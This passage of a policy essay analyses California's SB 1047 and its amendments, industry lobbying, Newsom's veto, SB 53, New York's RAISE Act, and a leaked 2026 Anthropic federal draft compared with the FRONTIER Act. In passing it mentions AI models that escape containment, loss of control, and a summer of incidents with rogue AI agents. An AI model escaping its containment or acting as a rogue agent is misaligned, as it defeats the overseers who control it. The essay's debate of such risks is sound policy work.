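| Whistleblower protection | Broad, including contractors | Direct employees, on matters about the protocol | Broad, with lighter duties for contractors |

In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the new bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The table roughly supports this. The biggest concession removed the Frontier Model Division, an agency that would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, issued safety guidance and advised the attorney general on violations. Anthropic also got a smaller fix to a possible catch-22, in which a developer might have been unable to let outsiders test a model until it had already tested the model. Other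 companies, academics and open-source developers had been negotiating too, so Anthropic wasn't solely responsible for the changes.

The amendments weakened some enforcement powers and strengthened others. Under the July text, the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation from 2026 onwards, even if it had hurt nobody. But a court could order a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The final text required harm or an imminent threat for the main fine, but not for a court order. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that existing California law would still have limited such orders to wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

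In a race, a court order that delays a model can matter far more than a fine. If a new model brings in $100 million a month, a three-month delay costs its developer $300 million, while the maximum fine for a first violation on a $100 million training run is $10 million. A company deciding whether to cut its testing short would have more reason to fear the delay. Anthropic criticized the power to order such delays in its August letter, calling it "a vector for overreach."

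The legislature limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic wanted to keep some enforcement against a developer that had no protocol, ignored its protocol or lied about it, even before any harm occurred. Under the final text, the attorney general could sue such a developer for a court order, but could not collect the main fine unless the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

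The amendments also widened the ban on using dangerous models. The July text barred a developer from using such a model "commercially or publicly", while the final text barred every use except training and evaluating that model or complying with the law. The final wording appears to cover a company that keeps a dangerous model to itself and uses it to build the next one, which is the case that Amodei, in November 2026, wanted a federal law to cover. However, the amendments narrowed the wording on risk. The earlier text required a developer to hold a model back if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm, and the final text changed this to "will" cause or "materially enable".

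Losing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill because, without a dedicated regulator, the attorney general would have had to learn of violations mainly from auditors, employees and the companies' own reports. The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably mattered less than it sounds, since the July text already defined reasonable assurance as less than practical certainty.

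On balance, the amendments kept the bill's core, including the protocols, the ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk and the whistleblower protections. The audits would have started two years earlier. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog counted SB 1047 among the bills that lawmakers had "defanged" that week, but reported that the liability framework was intact. The amendments did weaken the deterrent to some careless racing, because a developer could skimp on precautions without risking a fine until something went wrong or was about to. Neither the July text nor the amended bill limited how fast developers could move.

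Anthropic's full list of changes would have weakened the bill further. The state would have had no say in what a protocol contained, so a company could have complied by writing a weak one and following it. The attorney general could have stepped in before a disaster only if the protocol was missing, ignored or misrepresented, or if catastrophe was imminent, by which time a dangerous model might have been in use for months.

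### Was liability enough?

Anthropic mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or court orders for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. It instead proposed what it called deterrence, under which companies would write and publish their own protocols. If a company's protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if a terrorist or some other user had set the catastrophe off.

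Anthropic had some evidence for its position. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months refining its voluntary safety policy, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. A state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily have done worse. Anthropic also thought deterrence should appeal to honest skeptics, because it let them skip precautions against dangers they did not believe in, at their own risk.

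But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could remove the risk by spending $1 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the precaution is well worth its cost to society. Yet the developer's expected loss through liability is at most 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million. If liability is its only reason to be careful, it will save the $1 billion and take the risk.

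Liability works much better for smaller disasters. A rich developer could pay the full damages from a $500 million cyberattack, so it would have good reason to prevent one. Racing weakens this deterrent, though, because a company that expects to fail if it falls behind has little to fear from a lawsuit years later.

The Assembly committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late." A later analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a more balanced view: early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared or even make the risk impossible to reduce. Both dangers are real, but uncertainty about the right precautions is a better argument for a flexible standard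 than for having no standard until a disaster happens. "Reasonable care" is a flexible standard that courts have long applied in other fields.

Anthropic's timetable also counts against relying on liability. In August the company expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years, and thought detailed rules might make sense in perhaps two or three, once best practices were better established. On those estimates, such misuse could easily have become possible before the rules existed. Anthropic also acknowledged that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. It suggested stronger liability, private regulators or insurance rules to address this.

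Liability was therefore useful alongside pre-harm enforcement, but a poor substitute for it. Amodei seemed to accept this in July 2023, when he told the Senate that models should have to pass safety tests before release, but a year later his company asked California not to enforce the content of any test.

### Anthropic's answer to the governor

In July Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it requested, and said that it "may or may not" do so if the legislature made only some. The legislature made some of them, and in an August letter to Newsom, signed by Amodei, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this".

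The letter was favorable on the most important points. Anthropic judged that the bill would put a feasible burden on companies like itself. It pointed out that some developers still had no safety protocol, and that nothing prevented the others from making misleading statements about theirs. It also thought the bill would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk, not only in more powerful models. Its remaining complaints included the 72-hour deadline, the customer checks and the state's power to shape audits, but it expected these burdens to be manageable if officials used good judgment.

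Still, Anthropic's support fell well short of a campaign for the bill. It set out the pros and cons but never asked Newsom to sign. Anthropic believed that serious misuse might be a year away and that the bill would help prevent it, so it had grounds for a firmer recommendation. But it had relaxed its July conditions, and it said publicly that a bill that would bind Anthropic itself would probably do more good than harm, while most of the industry was fighting it.

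### OpenAI and the case for federal law

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but argued that the federal government should regulate it. He wrote that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security and that federal agencies had the expertise to manage them. He also warned that state laws would form a patchwork, that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

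Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This is mostly fair but not literally true. In his letter, Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models, and he objected to putting state agencies in charge of them, which is a criticism of the bill's enforcement provisions. But he did not object to what developers would have to do. He did not call the tests impractical, the audits intrusive, the threshold too low or the fines too high. According to Silicon Republic, Wiener also said that OpenAI acknowledged the bill could be implemented, but the letter contains no such acknowledgment.

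The warning that companies would leave California was weak. Wiener called it a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters (Fortune, 2024). A more realistic worry was that companies would avoid the bill by withholding their models from California. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised this in a letter that OpenAI quoted. The letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, cites Meta's decision that summer not to release one of its models in the European Union.

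The argument for federal law deserves more attention. A state attorney general's office is poorly equipped to judge whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, and a developer would rather deal with one set of rules than fifty. Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023, so OpenAI was at least consistent in wanting regulation at the federal level.

However, SB 1047 already dealt with much of this concern. State guidance and audit rules had to be consistent with guidance from NIST, a federal agency, and its US AI Safety Institute. A developer's duties under the bill did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. The bill also did not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it at any time by passing its own law. A company that wanted strong federal rules could have supported the bill as a stopgap.

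OpenAI offered no binding alternative. Its letter supported three federal bills. As the company described them, one gave congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research resources, and one addressed AI education and the workforce. None of those aims requires a frontier developer to test a model or hold one back. The letter also cited President Biden's executive order on AI and companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, but it did not mention licensing. In August 2024, then, the practical choice was between SB 1047 and no comparable law.

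Anthropic agreed at the time that national security risks "might be best handled at the federal level", but it feared that Congress would not act within the necessary window. Events since then have supported that fear. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in November 2026, more than two years into Anthropic's one-to-three-year window, Amodei was still setting out what a federal law on frontier AI should contain. Meanwhile, according to a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, California and New York passed AI safety laws in 2025, and Illinois passed one in 2026 that requires outside audits.

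OpenAI could not have known all this in advance. But Congress had not passed even a general data privacy law by 2024, and a company that thought frontier AI needed regulation should have given that some weight. Preferring federal to state regulation was a poor reason to oppose SB 1047 when there was no federal bill of similar strength to support instead.

### The other opponents

Meta's objections were more specific. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter in which Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for placing unrealistic duties on open-source developers. Meta gave away its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download and modify. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight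 AI models* explains that critics feared liability would discourage such releases and hurt startups that could not afford to train their own models.

This was probably the best-founded objection to the bill. A developer can't recall a model once strangers have copied it, and those strangers can remove its safeguards fairly cheaply. The Assembly committee's June analysis cited an OpenAI estimate that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning, or extra training, on the equivalent of about 200,000 tokens (small pieces of text). Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion. Yet the bill at that point made the original developer responsible for modified copies until someone had added nearly a third as much computing power as the original training threshold. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of modified copies.

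The August amendments helped by limiting critical harms to those that a developer's model had caused or "materially enabled". Meta would still have had to think about what other people might do with its models, but that is reasonable to ask when a model is sufficiently dangerous. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which are active in open-source AI but had no frontier models to protect, shared some of the concern. They supported Wiener's goals but asked him to change the bill so that it would not harm open-source developers.

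Google opposed the bill too. LAist reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft had sent lawmakers long letters in which they said little about whistleblower protections, and Google declined to comment on that subject. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that his bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's technology lead. These economic predictions would apply to almost any law strong enough to slow a race.

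Trade groups went further than the AI companies. The California Chamber of Commerce argued in its Assembly *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill, and recommended a national approach. In its later request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and to liability "regardless of culpability". Neither phrase describes the final bill well, because the bill required developers to take reasonable care and made the quality of their precautions relevant in court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also urged a veto and shared the concerns of Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another California Democrat in Congress, about the bill's scope.

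NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, called the catastrophic harms in the bill "theoretical" and cited research concluding that large language models posed no existential threat. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI a year earlier, so they could not easily have made the same argument.

Anthropic had predicted in July that trimming the bill would broaden its support, because most of the opposition was to provisions that had little to do with catastrophic risk. But the California Chamber of Commerce stayed opposed after the amendments, and OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill six days after Wiener announced them. In a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". The legislature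 had made only about half of Anthropic's changes, so this was not a complete test of the prediction. Even so, changes such as extending a reporting deadline from three days to fifteen will not win over opponents who reject any state law, or any duty based on hypothetical harms.

### Supporters inside the industry

Elon Musk said in late August that California should probably pass the bill, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI, once xAI trained a large enough model. Some employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google openly disagreed with their employers and signed a letter supporting the bill, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. Former OpenAI researchers criticized the company's stance, and TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that OpenAI accused them of mischaracterizing it.

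In June the Assembly committee began its analysis of SB 1047 with an open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies called for more transparency from the companies and warned that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signatories knew how the companies worked, and many of them stood to lose money if the bill hurt their employers. Their support makes it harder to dismiss SB 1047 as the work of people who did not understand AI, though they could have been wrong about what the law would do and may not have been typical of their colleagues.

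### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The Senate approved the final version the next day.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill mainly because of which models it covered. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wrote that any framework should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

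These reasons are not very convincing for catastrophic risk. If small models are also dangerous, that is a reason to regulate them as well as the large ones. The setting in which a company deploys a model matters a great deal for biased hiring or medical errors, but less for biological weapons, because a general-purpose chatbot that can help make one is dangerous even if most people use it for homework. A threshold based on training cost is crude, but it identifies the companies in the race. Newsom had a stronger argument for wanting a law that could adapt, though the bill would have let the state update its computing threshold every year from 2027.

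Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's central argument in his veto message. He rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", and agreed with Wiener that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. That last point is hard to reconcile with relying on liability alone. He shared the industry's worry about curtailing innovation, but it is unclear from the message how much the companies' lobbying influenced him.

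Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of massive corporations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Newsom announced the same day that he had enlisted leading figures in the field to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which his office presented as a way to turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

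## What have they done on other laws, in public and with money?

SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. A large developer had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. In its July 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no specific standards for the plans and did not require developers to be able to shut down their models. The committee proposed yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law did not include them. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

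New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

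Anthropic has generally backed such laws, while OpenAI, Google and Meta have more often tried to soften, replace or override them. The main exception is a federal bill Anthropic circulated privately in 2026, which was weaker in important ways than one already before Congress.

### OpenAI

OpenAI lobbied for lighter AI rules in Europe before Altman asked for strict ones in Washington. In June 2023, five weeks after his first Senate hearing, Time magazine published documents showing how the company had lobbied on the European Union's AI Act. The draft act put its heaviest duties, such as human oversight and record-keeping, on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022, OpenAI had told European officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently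 high-risk and gave their developers a shorter list of duties.

OpenAI had a reasonable case, since GPT-3 was not very dangerous, and Altman told the Senate much the same about GPT-4. But taken together, the company's positions would have applied strict rules only to models that nobody had built yet, not to the ones it was selling.

OpenAI was less opposed to SB 53 than it had been to SB 1047. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU code is fairly demanding. But a federal agreement could require as much or as little as the two sides chose, so a company might have replaced a legal duty with a contract it had helped to write. Earlier that year OpenAI had proposed to the White House that developers cooperate voluntarily with the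 federal government and get relief from state AI laws in return.

That August OpenAI also sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for his private messages about the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, replied that the company, which Elon Musk was suing, wanted to know who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side. Encode had filed a brief in the case, so a question about its funding was fair, but it is much harder to see how messages about a state safety bill were relevant to the lawsuit. NBC News found at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, and Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that this "doesn't seem great".

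OpenAI and Anthropic openly took opposite sides in Illinois over liability for AI catastrophes, as Munis (2026) reported in April in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill that would have protected a frontier developer from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion of damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said that bills like this focused on the most serious risks and helped avoid a patchwork of state rules.

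A merely careless developer would have owed nothing under that bill, even for a $1 billion disaster it could afford to pay for. Liability works best when the developer can pay. Anthropic opposed the bill, in line with its 2024 argument that liability was a better way to make companies careful than detailed rules. Illinois later enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires outside audits.

### Investors, Meta and Google

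Most of the money has gone into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna. By January 2026 it said it had raised $125 million. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but one of OpenAI's leaders was still paying to defeat supporters of state AI laws while another was asking for regulation.

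The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, a data analysis company, and had little to do with AI safety. Other legislators could still conclude that sponsoring an AI bill might lead to millions of dollars in spending against them. Meta set up its own super PACs for state races, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million.

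Reported lobbying spending is much smaller. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. The disclosures list totals and broad subjects, so they cannot show which clauses a company's lobbyists wanted to keep or remove.

Google has been less visible. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused. But Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps fund, opposed SB 53. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

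The four-month interval matters because a company that releases a model every six months could release and replace one between yearly audits. Altman and Hassabis both welcomed Amodei's September 2026 plan, which would put evaluators inside every frontier developer permanently. A company that can accept permanent evaluators has little reason to resist outside evaluation every four months, unless it objects to a state making the rule or to the proposal's details.

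### Anthropic's public positions

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. It argued that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their voluntary safety and disclosure programs. It also admitted that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many of its rivals already followed. The law would therefore require little change from Anthropic, though it would make those practices harder to abandon later.

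The final version of SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had requested in its letter on SB 1047. Companies would decide what went into their own plans and have 15 days to report an incident. In its endorsement, Anthropic praised this approach over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. That is consistent with the endorsement, in which Anthropic also asked for more detail about tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules.

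David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. Amodei replied that the company had not supported SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the biggest labs, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden startups, but the company may still have preferred rules it was already following.

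Anthropic was less supportive of the RAISE Act. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and could impose large fines on smaller companies for technical violations. His concern about smaller companies was weak, because the bill applied only to developers that had spent heavily on training. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the softened version that Hochul signed.

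The company's clearest stand was against the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Republicans in Congress tried to pass in the spring of 2025. In a New York Times op-ed quoted by Quartz, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that the country could end up with neither state laws nor a national policy. He proposed a federal transparency standard instead. A writer for Reason objected that his plan could leave companies with 50 burdensome transparency laws in the meantime. That would be a real burden, but a much smaller one than a decade without rules if Amodei is right about how fast AI is advancing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

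In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, had set up the group to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. The donation was about a sixth of what Leading the Future had reported raising. One of Public First Action's affiliated super PACs spent money to support Bores.

### The federal bill that leaked

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the framework Anthropic had published in June and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

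Congress already had a comparable bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with two more sponsors from each party. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had published in June. In September it was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
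|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a license and must show independence from the AI industry |
| Danger that justifies blocking a model | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Same numbers, with a longer list of causes |
| Who decides | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | The Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing and court review afterwards |
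| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Room to tighten later | Only through a new act of Congress | Commerce can write and update many of the rules |

Both bills rely on outside evaluators, but only the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the government much control over them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license an evaluator only after approving its methods and finding it independent of the industry. The evaluator would have a reason to be strict, because it would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

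Anthropic's draft had no such requirement. It allowed a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That would stop a company from paying extra for a good report, but the company could still choose a lenient evaluator and hire it again the next year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim (2026) quotes this in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* as one of the main objections to the draft.

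The bills differed most over how the government could stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days after making a preliminary determination that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the risk was too urgent, the Secretary could do so without warning the company first. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The fine for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day, so a company earning $100 million a month from a model could be fined up to $300 million a month for keeping it on sale.

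Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available while the Commerce Department argued in federal court for an order blocking it. The department would have to make its own detailed argument, even if an evaluator had already reported a danger. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

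The draft named only the costs of blocking the model, and Calvin objected that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. A judge would hear about that harm anyway, since Commerce would have to prove an imminent risk before getting an order. But even then, Commerce could lose because blocking the model would be expensive.

The bills were fairly similar on preemption. Both would have overridden the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, while leaving laws on child safety and many other subjects alone. Anthropic's draft went further and would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin said this would probably have made it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it already was. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

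The draft also did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could have tightened the rules. Hashim called this indefensible for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thought AI might be fully improving itself within a year. The draft also contradicted Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, in which the company had asked for regulators to be able to update rules as the technology changed.

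The FRONTIER Act has weaknesses of its own. It requires ongoing outside assessment only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very dangerous model without a licensed evaluator. Commerce could tighten the rules for companies already covered, but it could not lower the thresholds that decide which companies are covered, only raise them. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model might therefore need too little computing power to meet the threshold.

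Hashim praised the provisions in Anthropic's draft on security inside AI companies and on models that escape containment or automate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. But the draft would have eliminated so many state laws that he was not sure passing it was better than passing nothing.

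### Anthropic's first reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. He said that congressional offices wanted to see the June framework in legislative language, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. It lacked Amodei's September ideas on pacing because Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

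Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He said Anthropic had wanted any override of state laws to be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and to come only with a very strong federal standard. He called the wording "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would rewrite it to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He added that some members of Congress would not pass any AI law that did not limit regulation somewhere. He described the bargain fairly, but the FRONTIER Act had already offered a version of it without stopping states from suspending dangerous models.

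He defended the court process, comparing it to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that officials might abuse it. Anthropic had experienced this danger in June 2026, when the government used export controls to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft barred any agency other than Commerce from suspending a model, so the boundary between Commerce's power and the national security powers would have mattered a great deal.

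Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered the comparison with workplaces by noting that even there, the government can obtain a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He also argued that an AI catastrophe might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it later. He thought the government's action against Fable 5 was badly improvised and harmed relations with allies, and he took this as a reason to create a proper procedure with quick review. He seems right about this, because a court can end a mistaken suspension that costs a company some revenue, whereas a mistaken delay might let a model cause deaths before the hearing.

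Cimino made a better case on the damage threshold. Its figures of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law and also appear in the FRONTIER Act, so they cannot be the reason Anthropic's bill was weaker. He still accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

### "The strongest law we could get"

Amodei gave a much longer defense in early December 2026, replying on X to an AI safety advocate whose essay argued that Anthropic's lobbying did not match its public positions. The Chinese news site ifeng published a full translation of the reply in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). Amodei mainly claimed that Anthropic has always tried to get the strongest AI safety law that was politically achievable.

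Amodei traces the approach to SB 1047. Anthropic, which did not yet count as a large AI company, decided early on that the bill would fail unless at least one large company was willing to be neutral, and all of them hated it. Amodei says he spent hours a day for several weeks on the bill, wrote most of the company's letter, and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. Those companies wanted more concessions than Anthropic thought it could make while still supporting the bill. After sending Newsom the cautious letter, he also phoned him to repeat the company's position. He says one investor made mafia-like threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

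Amodei gives a similar account of SB 53. He says Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, which became one of the sources for the bill, but the bill's author had to compromise until at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic worked for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and Amodei believes the company played a key part in passing the Illinois law.

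He describes the leaked federal draft as a much smaller effort. Some congressional offices had asked for the June framework in formal language, and he told his staff to go ahead, to show that Anthropic was serious about it. He says the draft was not meant as a complete plan or even an opening position in a negotiation. He takes responsibility for two mistakes: the text looked like a finished bill, and its preemption was too broad. He also admits he had not read it. If Anthropic had been seriously trying to pass the bill, he writes, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

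The admission makes it less likely that Amodei deliberately asked for one thing in public and another in private, but it does little to reduce the company's responsibility for the text. Congressional staff could not have known that the chief executive had not read a document his company was giving them, and when it leaked, the spokesperson said that Congress should act on its policies. A legislator could easily have copied a clause from it into law.

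Amodei also maintains that Anthropic has asked for the same things in private as in its public framework and essays, but the draft is evidence against this. His June essay proposed that the government authorize and inspect private testers, while the draft let the testers certify themselves. Cimino had also already acknowledged that the wording on preemption did not match the framework's intentions. Hasty drafting might explain these differences, but both favored the companies.

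### Was a stronger law achievable?

The argument from political feasibility is strongest for SB 1047 and SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stronger bill, and signed SB 53, the weaker one, so asking for less did produce a law. Amodei also argues that safety advocates' aggressive push for such a strong bill in 2024 helped create the coalition that fought regulation in 2025 and 2026. This is possible, but trade groups also opposed SB 53, which demanded little, and Leading the Future attacked Bores even though Hochul had softened his bill. Much of the opposition seems to have been to any state regulation, so a milder SB 1047 might not have prevented it.

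Whether a strong bill can pass also depends on what the companies do. If SB 53 had to be weak because large developers would have fought anything stronger, those developers cannot excuse themselves by saying nothing stronger could pass. Anthropic has a better excuse because it was trying to persuade the others. But that excuse weakens as the company grows. According to Amodei, a bill in 2024 needed a large AI company to support it or at least stay neutral, and Anthropic was too small to count. By late 2026 Anthropic was one of the largest, so its support for a strong bill could help it pass.

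Feasibility explains very little about the leaked draft. Three Republicans and three Democrats had already sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which included licensed evaluators and emergency orders. The bill might never have passed, but Anthropic had no need to ask for less than its sponsors were already offering. The political climate was also getting more favorable. Hashim points out that the sponsors wrote their bill before a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents and public warnings from employees.

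Amodei instead defends the court process on its merits. In his experience, agencies with unlimited discretion often become lax because nobody makes them follow a rigorous procedure, while agencies that must explain themselves, such as to a court, tend to be stricter. He may well be right, but the FRONTIER Act also requires a written finding, a hearing and court review. It would provide most of the benefit he describes while letting the government stop the model in the meantime.

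### When does a weak law lead to a stronger one?

A weak law can be worth passing even if it does little by itself. It may make companies report accidents that lead legislators to do more, or it may create an office whose staff learn how to regulate AI. But it can also end up being the last AI law passed for years.

Suppose current state laws provide 2 units of protection, a weak federal law would provide 3, and a strong one would provide 10. Suppose also that if Congress passes nothing now, there is a 40 percent chance of a strong law later. Waiting then provides 5.2 units on average (40 percent of 10 plus 60 percent of 2). Passing the weak law provides an average of 5.8 if the chance of a strong one stays at 40 percent, but 3.7 if that chance falls to 10 percent. On these numbers, the weak law is better than waiting only if the chance of a strong one stays above about 31 percent.

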